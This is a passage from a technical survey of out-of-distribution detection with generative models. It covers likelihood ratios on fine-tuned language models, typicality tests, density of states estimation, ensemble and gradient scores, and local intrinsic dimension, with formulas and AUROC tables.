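The ratio greatly improves detection on the Enron emails but makes it worse on text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to evade filters, and that the SpamAssassin emails include technical headers. The original model also assigns such strings low probability, so dividing by its likelihood removes some of the evidence that the messages are out-of-distribution. Training the background model on actual spam solves the problem but makes the method a supervised spam filter, and ordinary classifiers trained on the same labels also score above 0.99 on all three collections.

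Questions are harder because they are short. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, the ratio for the question alone usually scored general-knowledge questions as more in-distribution than mathematics questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had MetaMath answer each question first. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it did a needless calculation and gave 30 as the final answer. The researchers then computed the ratio for the answer, either by itself or given the question.

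| Fine-tuned model | OOD questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| MetaMath | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Law-chat | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Law-chat | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law-chat | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The score that works best for the mathematics model ranks almost every pair wrongly for the legal model on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Only the score computed from the answer alone stays above 0.5 throughout. Zhang and colleagues had no theoretical reason to prefer one version and chose by experiment, which requires having OOD questions.

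### When fine-tuning changes too little

The average log-ratio on familiar text is $\mathrm{KL}(P,B) - \mathrm{KL}(P,M)$, where $P$ is the distribution of familiar text, $B$ the original model and $M$ the fine-tuned one. It can't exceed $\mathrm{KL}(P,B)$, which measures how poorly the original model fits familiar text. If the pretraining data already contained plenty of similar text, $\mathrm{KL}(P,B)$ is small and fine-tuning has little to improve. Very light fine-tuning also keeps the log-ratio close to zero for every text, because $M$ stays close to $B$. Small log-ratios can still rank texts correctly, but chance differences between the two models then affect the ranking more.

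Fine-tuning can also improve the model's predictions for unfamiliar text. A model fine-tuned on bank customers' questions about transfers also learns how bank customers write, which helps it predict questions about balances. This reduces the difference between in-distribution and OOD text, and may be one reason near-OOD results are lower than far-OOD ones.

Even defining what counts as familiar is harder with current chat models. Hofmann and colleagues note that these models' training data are often secret and extremely broad, and that the models are trained in several phases, each with different data. To compute the ratio, a user must choose which earlier phase to use as the background and have token probabilities from both the chat model and the earlier one.

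### Features that lose the difference

Two inputs with the same features always get the same feature-based score, whatever the background model. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with texts of two tokens and two features per token. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that averages the token features can't separate them, although the individual tokens differ clearly.

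AP-OOD replaces the plain average with learned weighted averages that can give particular tokens more weight. On the summarization model that received CNN and Daily Mail articles, it achieved an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features. It also beat a relative Mahalanobis distance that had access to auxiliary web text, regardless of how much text was available.

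Even features that preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can give the wrong ranking. Saghir described each text by nine numbers, mostly measuring how a model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer, and used a Mahalanobis-type distance from normal texts as the score. For hate speech, this score had an AUROC of 0.444 after matching for length, although a simple classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 0.644. For ironic tweets, with non-ironic tweets as the familiar data, the score's AUROC was 0.435.

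A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its center plus a term for the spread around that center. The hateful texts had a center farther from the reference than the normal ones, but they clustered so much more tightly that their average squared distance was smaller. This is the same failure that occurs when narrow data lies inside broad data, here in a learned feature space. When Saghir equalized the spread of the two groups, the AUROC for hate speech rose to 0.545. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam had been more spread out than normal messages, which had made it easier to detect by distance.

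## Typicality tests and density of states estimation

A score that flags only large distances or low densities can miss tightly clustered data, such as the hateful texts in Saghir's tests. A typicality test flags an input if its likelihood is much higher or much lower than is usual for familiar inputs.

### The center of a Gaussian is not typical

Take again standard Gaussian noise with 3,072 values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the center, where every value is 0. Yet samples almost never land near the center, because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the center grows as $r^{3071}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The share of samples at distance $r$ is proportional to the product of the two:

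$$r^{3071}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

This product is largest at $r = \sqrt{3071} \approx 55.4$, which is almost the square root of the dimension. Samples' distances from the center vary by only about 0.7 around that value, and fewer than one sample in a thousand lies outside the range from 53 to 58. The log-density is 1,536 nats higher at the center than at a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near the center.

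Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that the failures they reported a year earlier have the same cause. A completely black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a Fashion-MNIST model, but the model never generated one.

The typical set describes where samples fall without mentioning distance. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. For a distribution with density $p$ and entropy $H$, a sequence of $N$ inputs belongs to the typical set if

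$$\left|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(x_i) \;-\; H\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The entropy is the expected value of $-\log p(x)$, so the average over many independent samples approaches it. A long enough sequence lies in the set with a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

For one draw from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in $d$ dimensions, the condition becomes

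$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\,d - \frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

which describes a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A single draw is enough here because its log-density is already a sum of $d$ independent terms, so the averaging takes place inside the input. In the example with 3,072 values, the negative log-likelihood has a mean of 4,359 nats and a standard deviation of only 39.

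### A test for batches

Nobody can derive the typical set of a neural network on paper, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate what they need from data. Their test judges a batch of $N$ inputs that all come from the same source:

1. Train a density model and compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training set. This serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of size $N$, with replacement, from held-out familiar data. For each batch, compute how far its average negative log-likelihood is from the training average.
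3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
4. For a new batch, compute the same difference and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The test works with any model that gives a likelihood, and only the last step has to wait for the new data.

One could also estimate the entropy from the model's own samples, which would match the definition more closely, but this worked much worse. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and batches of 25, the test flagged every batch of NotMNIST letters when it used the training average and none when it used samples, whose likelihoods were more spread out. However, the training average estimates $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P,M)$, the entropy of the familiar data plus the model's error on that data, rather than the model's entropy. In practice, the test checks whether a batch has the same average likelihood as the training data, which is not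 quite the same as checking whether it lies in the model's typical set.

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. On familiar batches the share was never above 5 percent.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
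| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the dataset pair where Bishop's rule fails, the typicality test needs only ten house-number images to detect them reliably. A standard t-test for a difference between average likelihoods did about as well as the typicality test on most pairs, so the gain comes mainly from flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, rather than from how the threshold is set.

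An older version of the idea, from *WAIC, but Why?*, tests the latent codes of a normalizing flow. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) calls it the typicality test in latent space. The codes should follow a standard Gaussian, so the test flags codes far from the shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their dimension. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, this test flagged no MNIST batches, even at size 25, but it flagged 96 percent of NotMNIST batches of size 2, compared with 8 percent for the test using the full likelihood. They suggest that the full likelihood may help on MNIST because it includes the volume term, which the latent test omits.

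### Why single inputs are harder

A detector that screens patients' samples or camera images usually has to judge each input separately. Batches are easier to classify because averaging log-likelihoods over $N$ inputs divides the random variation by $\sqrt{N}$ but leaves the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar means unchanged. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means differ by 1.5 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test flags about 14 percent of single unfamiliar inputs, 98 percent of batches of 10, and practically every batch of 25.

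The theory also offers less support for testing single inputs. The result that samples lie in the typical set concerns long sequences, and it holds for a single sample from the Gaussian only because the sample's values are independent. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) know of similar results for only two other settings, log-concave distributions (which have a single peak) and stationary ergodic processes (long sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout). Neither setting describes photographs, whose likelihoods depend heavily on how simple the picture is and so vary widely even within one data set.

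A two-sided test misjudges in-distribution inputs with extremely high or low likelihoods. When Morningstar and colleagues applied the typicality test to single images, the CIFAR-10 photographs it most confidently misclassified as out-of-distribution were those with uniform backgrounds, which have the highest likelihoods, and those with noisy backgrounds, which have the lowest.

Wang and colleagues evaluated a similar two-sided test, which flags single images whose likelihood is far from the median for in-distribution images. With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77. The pattern was the same for a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels, whose AUROC on SVHN was 0.02 with plain likelihood and 0.76 with the two-sided test. A model therefore doesn't have to be a neural network to assign higher likelihoods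 to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

Flagging inputs with unusually high likelihoods, as the typicality test does, mostly adds false alarms on data where unfamiliar inputs seldom get high likelihoods. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the typicality test did worse than the plain likelihood on every aggregate measure on tabular data. The test helped on only one data set, which was also the only one where the plain likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5.

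### Unfamiliar data with ordinary likelihoods

No batch size helps if the unfamiliar data have the same average likelihood as the familiar data. With $Q$ for the distribution of the unfamiliar data and $M$ for the model, this happens when

$$H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q,M) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P,M)$$

The model fits the unfamiliar data worse, but their entropy is lower by just enough to make up for it.

Under the Gaussian with 3,072 values, unfamiliar data can have exactly the same average log-likelihood as familiar data. If the first 1,536 values have variance 0.5 and the others have variance 1.5, the KL divergence from the model is about 221 nats, and the entropy is lower than that of the familiar data by the same amount. These two differences cancel, so the average log-likelihood is still −4,359, and the spread is nearly the same too. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme case, an input made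 by drawing two numbers from a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$ and repeating the pair until the input is full. Its average squared value is exactly 1, so it lies exactly on the shell and gets the best possible typicality score despite the repetition.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, as the batch size grows, their test detects any other source unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's. They call this limitation reasonable, and note that a higher-entropy model has a larger typical set and so may miss more sources this way. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) concludes that the test should be powerful only against changes that shift the average log-likelihood.

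Such coincidences occur with real images. In the results above, the PixelCNN gave NotMNIST letters almost exactly the likelihoods it gave clothes, so the test flagged 1 percent of the letter batches at every batch size. A test that compares batches with the training images themselves flagged all letter batches of size 10, so the difference was easy to detect without the likelihoods. The VAE trained on the same clothes separated the letters from the clothes almost perfectly, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

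When Glow was trained on CelebA faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces. The average likelihood of the photographs was even closer to the training average than that of new faces, so any threshold that flagged the photographs would have flagged the faces first. Nalisnick and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods.

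They also failed to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, flagging only about 20 percent of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images per batch. They explain this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, which is inaccurate because the two have different classes. But both were selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their similar likelihoods are unsurprising.

### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues apply the idea of typicality to several statistics of a single input. Their method, density of states estimation (DoSE), takes its name from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system have a given value of some quantity, such as energy. DoSE estimates how often familiar inputs have a given value of a statistic, such as the likelihood the model assigns them.

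1. Set aside a random tenth of the training set and train a density model on the rest.
2. Compute the statistics $T_1(x), \dots, T_J(x)$ for every training input.
3. Fit a density estimate to these values.
4. Score the training inputs and the held-out inputs by how rare their values are.
5. Check that the two groups have similar scores.
6. Choose what share of held-out inputs the detector may reject, and set the threshold accordingly. Flag any new input that scores beyond it.

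The main version of step 3 uses kernel density estimation. It places a small Gaussian bump $\phi$ of width $h_j$ on each of the $n$ training values of a statistic and averages them:

$$\hat g_j(t) = \frac{1}{n h_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(\frac{t - T_j(x_i)}{h_j}\right)$$

The score adds up the results over all statistics, and high values are suspicious:

$$S(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \hat g_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

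Kernel estimates work poorly for whole images, because no training image is close to a new one in thousands of dimensions. They work well for a single number, such as a likelihood, and they don't assume that normal values lie near an average. If the likelihoods of familiar inputs form two separate groups, an input whose likelihood falls between them is rare and gets a high score, whereas the typicality test would classify it as normal.

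The other version of step 3 fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to all the statistics together. The SVM learns a boundary around most of the training points. Before fitting it, Morningstar and colleagues rotate and rescale the statistics so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Neither version needs labels or OOD examples, and both work with a model that someone has already trained. The statistics depend on the type of model:

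| Model | Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | KL divergence between the image's codes and the prior | $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x),\, p(z))$ |
| VAE | Cross-entropy, or how unlikely the codes are under the prior | $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)]$ |
| VAE | Entropy of the encoder's distribution over codes | $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z \mid x)]$ |
| VAE | Reconstruction quality, called distortion | $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)]$ |
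| VAE | Estimate of the log-likelihood from 16 weighted codes | $\log p_\theta(x)$, approximately |
| Flow | Log-likelihood | $\log p_\theta(x)$ |
| Flow | Log-density of the code, or latent term | $\log p_Z(f(x))$ |
| Flow | Volume term, or Jacobian term | $\log \lvert \det \partial f/\partial x \rvert$ |

The VAE statistics require random codes, so an image's score could change between runs. Morningstar and colleagues avoid this by deriving the random seed from the image.

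### A bound that doesn't choose the statistics

To explain what makes a density useful for typicality, the paper proves a bound for a batch of $N$ familiar inputs. Let $m$ be the density of any model $M$, and let $Y$ be the difference between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the true entropy:

$$Y = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log m(X_i) - H(P)$$

The mean of $Y$ is $\mathrm{KL}(P,M)$ and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}_P[\log m(X)]/N$. The average of $Y^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance, and Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on large differences:

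$$\Pr\left(|Y| \ge \epsilon\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P,M)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_P[\log m(X)]/N}{\epsilon^2}$$

The KL term acts as a bias that shifts every batch by the same amount, and the other term is the variance. Ordinary training reduces only the KL divergence. This is enough for large batches, because dividing by $N$ makes the variance term small. For a single input, dividing by $N = 1$ leaves the variance term unchanged, so the density that fits the data best may not be the best one for judging whether the input is typical.

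In the Gaussian example with a perfect model, the KL divergence is zero and the variance is 1,536. The bound guarantees that at most 1 percent of familiar inputs have a negative log-likelihood more than 392 nats from the entropy. The actual 1 percent threshold is about 101 nats, so the bound is loose.

Choosing the statistics that make the bound smallest is difficult because the true entropy $H(P)$ is unknown. Morningstar and colleagues have to replace it with the training average, as in the typicality test, and when they did, several statistics got values too close to tell apart. The bound also applies to densities over whole inputs, while a kernel estimate is a density over values of a statistic. The paper describes the step from one to the other as a heuristic.

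A deeper problem is that the bound doesn't depend on the unfamiliar distribution. A small value means that few familiar inputs will look atypical, which limits false alarms, but it doesn't indicate how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. Morningstar and colleagues therefore combine all the statistics instead of choosing among them.

### Photographs hidden among faces

DoSE did best where the typicality test had no usable signal. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent and volume terms, so an unusually high value of one can cancel an unusually low value of the other. When Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms against each other for the CelebA model, the CIFAR-10 photographs were noticeably shifted from the faces, but in a direction that left the sum almost unchanged.

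All images with the same likelihood lie on a line with slope −1 in such a plot. Bishop's rule accepts everything on one side of such a line. The typicality test accepts a strip between two parallel lines, so it still accepts a group of images that shifts along the strip. DoSE also limits each term separately.

The Gaussian data with variances 0.5 and 1.5 show the same effect. Compared with familiar data, the first half of the values raises the log-likelihood by 384 nats and the second half lowers it by the same amount, so the total is ordinary. Each half's contribution normally varies by only about 28 nats, so either half alone would be enough to identify the data as out-of-distribution.

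The table gives AUROCs for single images, averaged over five trained models or computed from all five together.

| Model, familiar / OOD data | Plain likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE, kernel estimates | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Glow, CelebA / SVHN | 0.008 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
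| Glow, CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| Glow, SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Glow, CelebA / mirrored faces | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.945 | 0.985 |

When a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on SVHN, the typicality test corrects most of the plain likelihood's failure, and DoSE corrects most of what remains. Unlike many of the ratios in earlier sections, DoSE loses little accuracy relative to the plain likelihood when the two data sets are swapped. Across all the tests in the paper, DoSE had an average rank of 1.2 among five methods. The plain likelihood averaged 2.2, ahead of the typicality test at 2.7, because many of the pairs are easy and a one-sided threshold on them is hard to improve on.

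Detection remains close to chance for CIFAR-100 and for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, where the score with kernel estimates is 0.533. Splitting the likelihood does not help if both parts look typical of in-distribution data.

The 0.985 in the last row of the table is odd, because mirroring a face leaves it a face and few people would notice the change. The score must depend on some fine detail that mirroring alters but that has little to do with what the picture shows. Such details may also have helped to separate CIFAR-10 from the faces.

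The result also depends on the particular flow, not just on the density it has learned. Two flows can assign every image the same likelihood but divide it differently between the latent and volume terms, because a flow can rearrange the codes without changing their overall Gaussian distribution. In later tests with flow-matching models, Bomatter and colleagues found that DoSE had a much smaller advantage over the typicality test on the same image pairs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) reports the same for most disturbances of brain recordings.

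### Useless and misleading statistics

DoSE can only detect an input if at least one statistic has a rare value for it. For example, DoSE can detect an input at the center of a high-dimensional Gaussian using the distance from the center or the largest coordinate, which is normally well above zero. It cannot detect this input using the first coordinate alone, because 0 is that coordinate's most common value.

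Morningstar and colleagues tested the effect of adding unhelpful statistics. They started with the scores for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and added random statistics with the same distribution for clothes and digits. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by about 1 percent, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04. Misleading statistics, which gave every digit the most typical value possible, did more damage, with about 100 noticeably lowering the AUROC for kernel estimates and about 20 for the SVM. The paper concludes that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully.

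This conclusion probably depends on the two datasets being easy to tell apart. Adding $k$ useless statistics adds noise of about $\sqrt{k}$ nats to the difference between two inputs' scores. With 10,000 of them the noise is about 100 nats, so the AUROC could only have stayed high if the digits originally scored hundreds of nats above the clothes. If every unfamiliar input instead scored 3 nats above every familiar one, the AUROC would start at 1, but 100 useless statistics would lower it to about 0.62. The choice of statistics therefore matters much more for near-OOD data, where the gaps are small.

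### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding the logarithms of the kernel estimates multiplies the densities, which gives the correct joint density only if the statistics are independent for familiar data. They are not independent, because a flow's log-likelihood is the sum of its other two statistics, so any two of the three determine the third. Similarly, a VAE's KL divergence is its cross-entropy minus its entropy.

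Overlapping statistics give some evidence too much weight. Suppose two independent statistics follow a standard Gaussian on familiar data, so that a value $t$ adds $t^2/2$ to the score, apart from a constant. An input with values 3 and 0 scores 4.5, and one with values 0 and 2.5 scores about 3.1. If the detector also includes two near-copies of the second statistic, the scores become 4.5 and about 9.4, which reverses the order of the inputs even though the copies add no information.

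The product can also miss inputs that break a correlation. Suppose two such statistics have a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An input with the values 1.5 and −1.5 gets the same score as one with 1.5 and 1.5, since each value is common by itself. But the difference between the two statistics has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so a difference of 3 should clearly mark the first input as anomalous.

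A support vector machine fitted to all the statistics together can account for such correlations, which may be why it did better than the kernel estimates on CelebA against CIFAR-10. It did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so other factors matter too. Dependence between the statistics does not invalidate the false-alarm rate in either version, because the threshold comes from the combined scores of held-out inputs, but it does affect how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches at that rate.

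### Models that memorize their training images

DoSE learns from the training images which values of its summary statistics are common, then checks how common a new image's values are. If the model has memorized its training set, new images from the same distribution have values that look rare by comparison, and DoSE has trouble telling them from out-of-distribution images.

Morningstar and colleagues found that both VAEs and Glow models memorized their training data heavily unless prevented. For Glow, they penalized large weights. For VAEs, they initially multiplied the KL divergence between codes and prior by 100, so that the codes could hold little detail about individual images, and halved this factor every three epochs. They measured memorization with a standard calibration error that compares the DoSE scores of training and held-out images. With these precautions, the error was around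 1 percent for most models. Bomatter and Gouk use a simpler method, fitting the kernel estimates to held-out data.

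## Other summary statistics and ways to combine them

For flows, DoSE uses only the likelihood and the two terms that add up to it. Other statistics measure what the likelihood leaves out, such as how much separately trained models disagree about an input or how strongly the input would change a model's parameters.

### Disagreement across an ensemble

Density models trained on the same data from different random starting points should agree about familiar inputs, but nothing in their training makes them agree about unfamiliar ones. *WAIC, but Why?* builds a score from this idea and names it after the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, a statistical estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

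$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are taken over five models, and a low score suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.075 with a single model's likelihood to 1.000 with the five-model score on SVHN, and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA. With VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, it rose only from 0.423 to 0.766 on MNIST.

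The variance must be responsible for the gain on SVHN, because Nalisnick and colleagues had found that averaging five Glow models changes almost nothing. In their experiments, the log-likelihood of SVHN was about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, higher than that of CIFAR-10. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, a standard deviation of only 48 nats between models on SVHN is enough to offset this difference if the models agree closely on CIFAR-10. This is about 1 percent of the log-likelihood of a typical SVHN image.

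*WAIC, but Why?* argues that WAIC should not work in theory. For an ensemble of Gaussians fitted to Gaussian data, WAIC falls steadily with distance from the center, as the likelihood does, so it can't flag inputs that lie too close to the center. Glow's codes for house numbers lie closer to the center than its codes for CIFAR-10 photographs, so WAIC should miss them. To explain why it works anyway, the paper tentatively suggests that the likelihoods of images very different from the training data depend heavily on a model's initialization and settings.

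If so, WAIC would work less well with a model that gives more reproducible likelihoods. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of only 0.332 on SVHN. The variance between the models was about the same on both datasets. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow.

*Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (Laine and Tomlin, 2020) uses an ensemble differently, flagging any input that is atypical under at least one member. Laine and Tomlin generated data from a mixture of 20 Gaussians in 100 dimensions and fitted five models of the same form, so a perfect fit was possible. Each fitted model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so it assigned high density to the gaps between true clusters. Only about 40 percent of the samples from a fitted model were typical of the true distribution.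 The models made different mistakes, so requiring an input to be typical under all of them rules out many regions that a single model would wrongly accept. Laine and Tomlin tested this only on synthetic data. Each added model also increases false alarms unless the thresholds become more lenient.

### Gradients, layer by layer

Like the developers of ROSE, Dauncey and colleagues score an input by the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, but they approximate the Fisher information matrix much more crudely. Their Glow model has about 44 million parameters, so the full matrix would take up some 7,700 terabytes. In the small parts they could compute, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They therefore treat each layer's block of the matrix as a multiple of the identity, which leaves only the squared length of the layer's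 gradient:

$$f_j(x) = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

The detector works as follows:

1. Compute $f_j$ in every layer for held-out familiar inputs.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the values of $\log f_j$, separately for each layer.
3. For a new input, add up the negative log-densities of its values over all layers, and flag the input if the sum is high.

Gradient lengths differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers would dominate a single overall length.

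The gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the density itself. An invertible map $f$ changes the log-density by $-\log|\det \partial f/\partial x|$, which contains no model parameters and so adds nothing to the gradient. The effect on the plain likelihood can be large. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the bits per dimension changed by 0.18 to 1.76, depending on the image. By comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 experiments was 1.07.

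The table compares their AUROCs with those of the typicality test on the same Glow models.

| Familiar / OOD data | Typicality, single images | Gradients, single images | Typicality, batches of 5 | Gradients, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
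| Traffic signs / SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet / CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.851 |
| ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.671 |

For single images, the gradients help most when the training set is narrow, such as faces or traffic signs. On the hardest pairs, using batches improves the gradient method more than it improves typicality. The gradient method adds the images' gradients before measuring the length, so directions shared by the whole batch add up while random ones partly cancel. With diffusion models, neither method was consistently better, though the gradient method had the higher average. Both did poorly with a VAE that generated poor samples.

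Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, rescale the gradient using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and compute one score statistic for the whole model. Without the rescaling, the gradient length of a PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.801 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.267 on the reverse pair. With it, the figures were 0.641 and 0.954. The rescaling therefore lowered the AUROC on the first pair but avoided a reversed ranking on the second.

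They combine this statistic with typicality because the two can fail on different inputs. For example, if a Gaussian model of 3,072 values has only its means as parameters, the score statistic of a batch is the squared length of the sum of its inputs. An input at the center scores 0, so the score test accepts it, but typicality easily flags it. The reverse happens with two inputs drawn from the same Gaussian if all their minus signs are removed. Their squared values don't change, so typicality doesn't flag them, but their score statistic averages about 10,060. For unaltered pairs, the average is 6,144 and the standard deviation is about 157. A single input with its minus signs removed escapes both tests, since for one input they depend only on its squared length.

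### Local intrinsic dimension and two thresholds

High density in a tiny volume amounts to little probability, so Kamkari and colleagues estimate the volume through the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which an input can vary while staying in the region that the model considers likely. A point on a circle drawn in a plane has an LID of 1. Suppose the likely region extends a distance $\sigma$ in these directions and a much smaller distance $\varepsilon$ in the rest of the $d$ directions. Its volume is then proportional to

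$$\varepsilon^{d}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}$$

so each direction lost shrinks the volume by a factor of $\sigma/\varepsilon$.

For a flow, the estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of singular values above a threshold $\tau$ in the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to its code. Each singular value measures how far the flow stretches the code in one direction. For a diffusion model, the method adds slight noise to many copies of the image and records the direction in which the model would move each copy. These directions should point back at the likely region, so the number of independent directions is the number in which the image cannot vary. Subtracting this number from the image's dimension $d$ gives the LID.

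Performance depends heavily on $\tau$. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the flow's AUROC was 0.730 with a tiny fixed $\tau$ and 0.936 when Kamkari and colleagues set $\tau$ so that the average LID of training images matched a nearest-neighbor estimate. Setting $\tau$ this way requires only in-distribution data.

The detector flags an input if its likelihood is below one threshold or its LID is below another. The table compares its AUROCs with those of earlier methods on the same models.

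| Familiar / OOD data | Flow, mutated background | Flow, complexity correction | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, low-noise background | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.829 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 | 0.553 | 0.648 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.781 | 0.912 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.302 | 0.771 | 0.987 | 0.326 | 0.996 |
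| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.944 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.224 | 0.996 |

The ratio with the low-noise background comes from Goodier and Campbell, who had not reported results for the reverse pairs. On those pairs, the ratio usually ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than the training data. Kamkari and colleagues had to adapt it to a different kind of diffusion model, which may explain part of the failure.

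The two-threshold figures are somewhat optimistic. A single threshold gives one detection rate for each false-alarm rate, but with two there are many ways to divide the same false alarms between likelihood and LID. Kamkari and colleagues use the OOD data to find the best division at each point of the curve. One option is always to switch the LID threshold off, so their result can never be worse than the likelihood alone, though a user who fixed the division in advance could do worse. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the flow's AUROC is 0.987 both with two thresholds and with the likelihood alone.

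The flow version also needs the full matrix of derivatives, which has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns for a small color image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for flow-matching models.

### The likelihood path of an autoencoder

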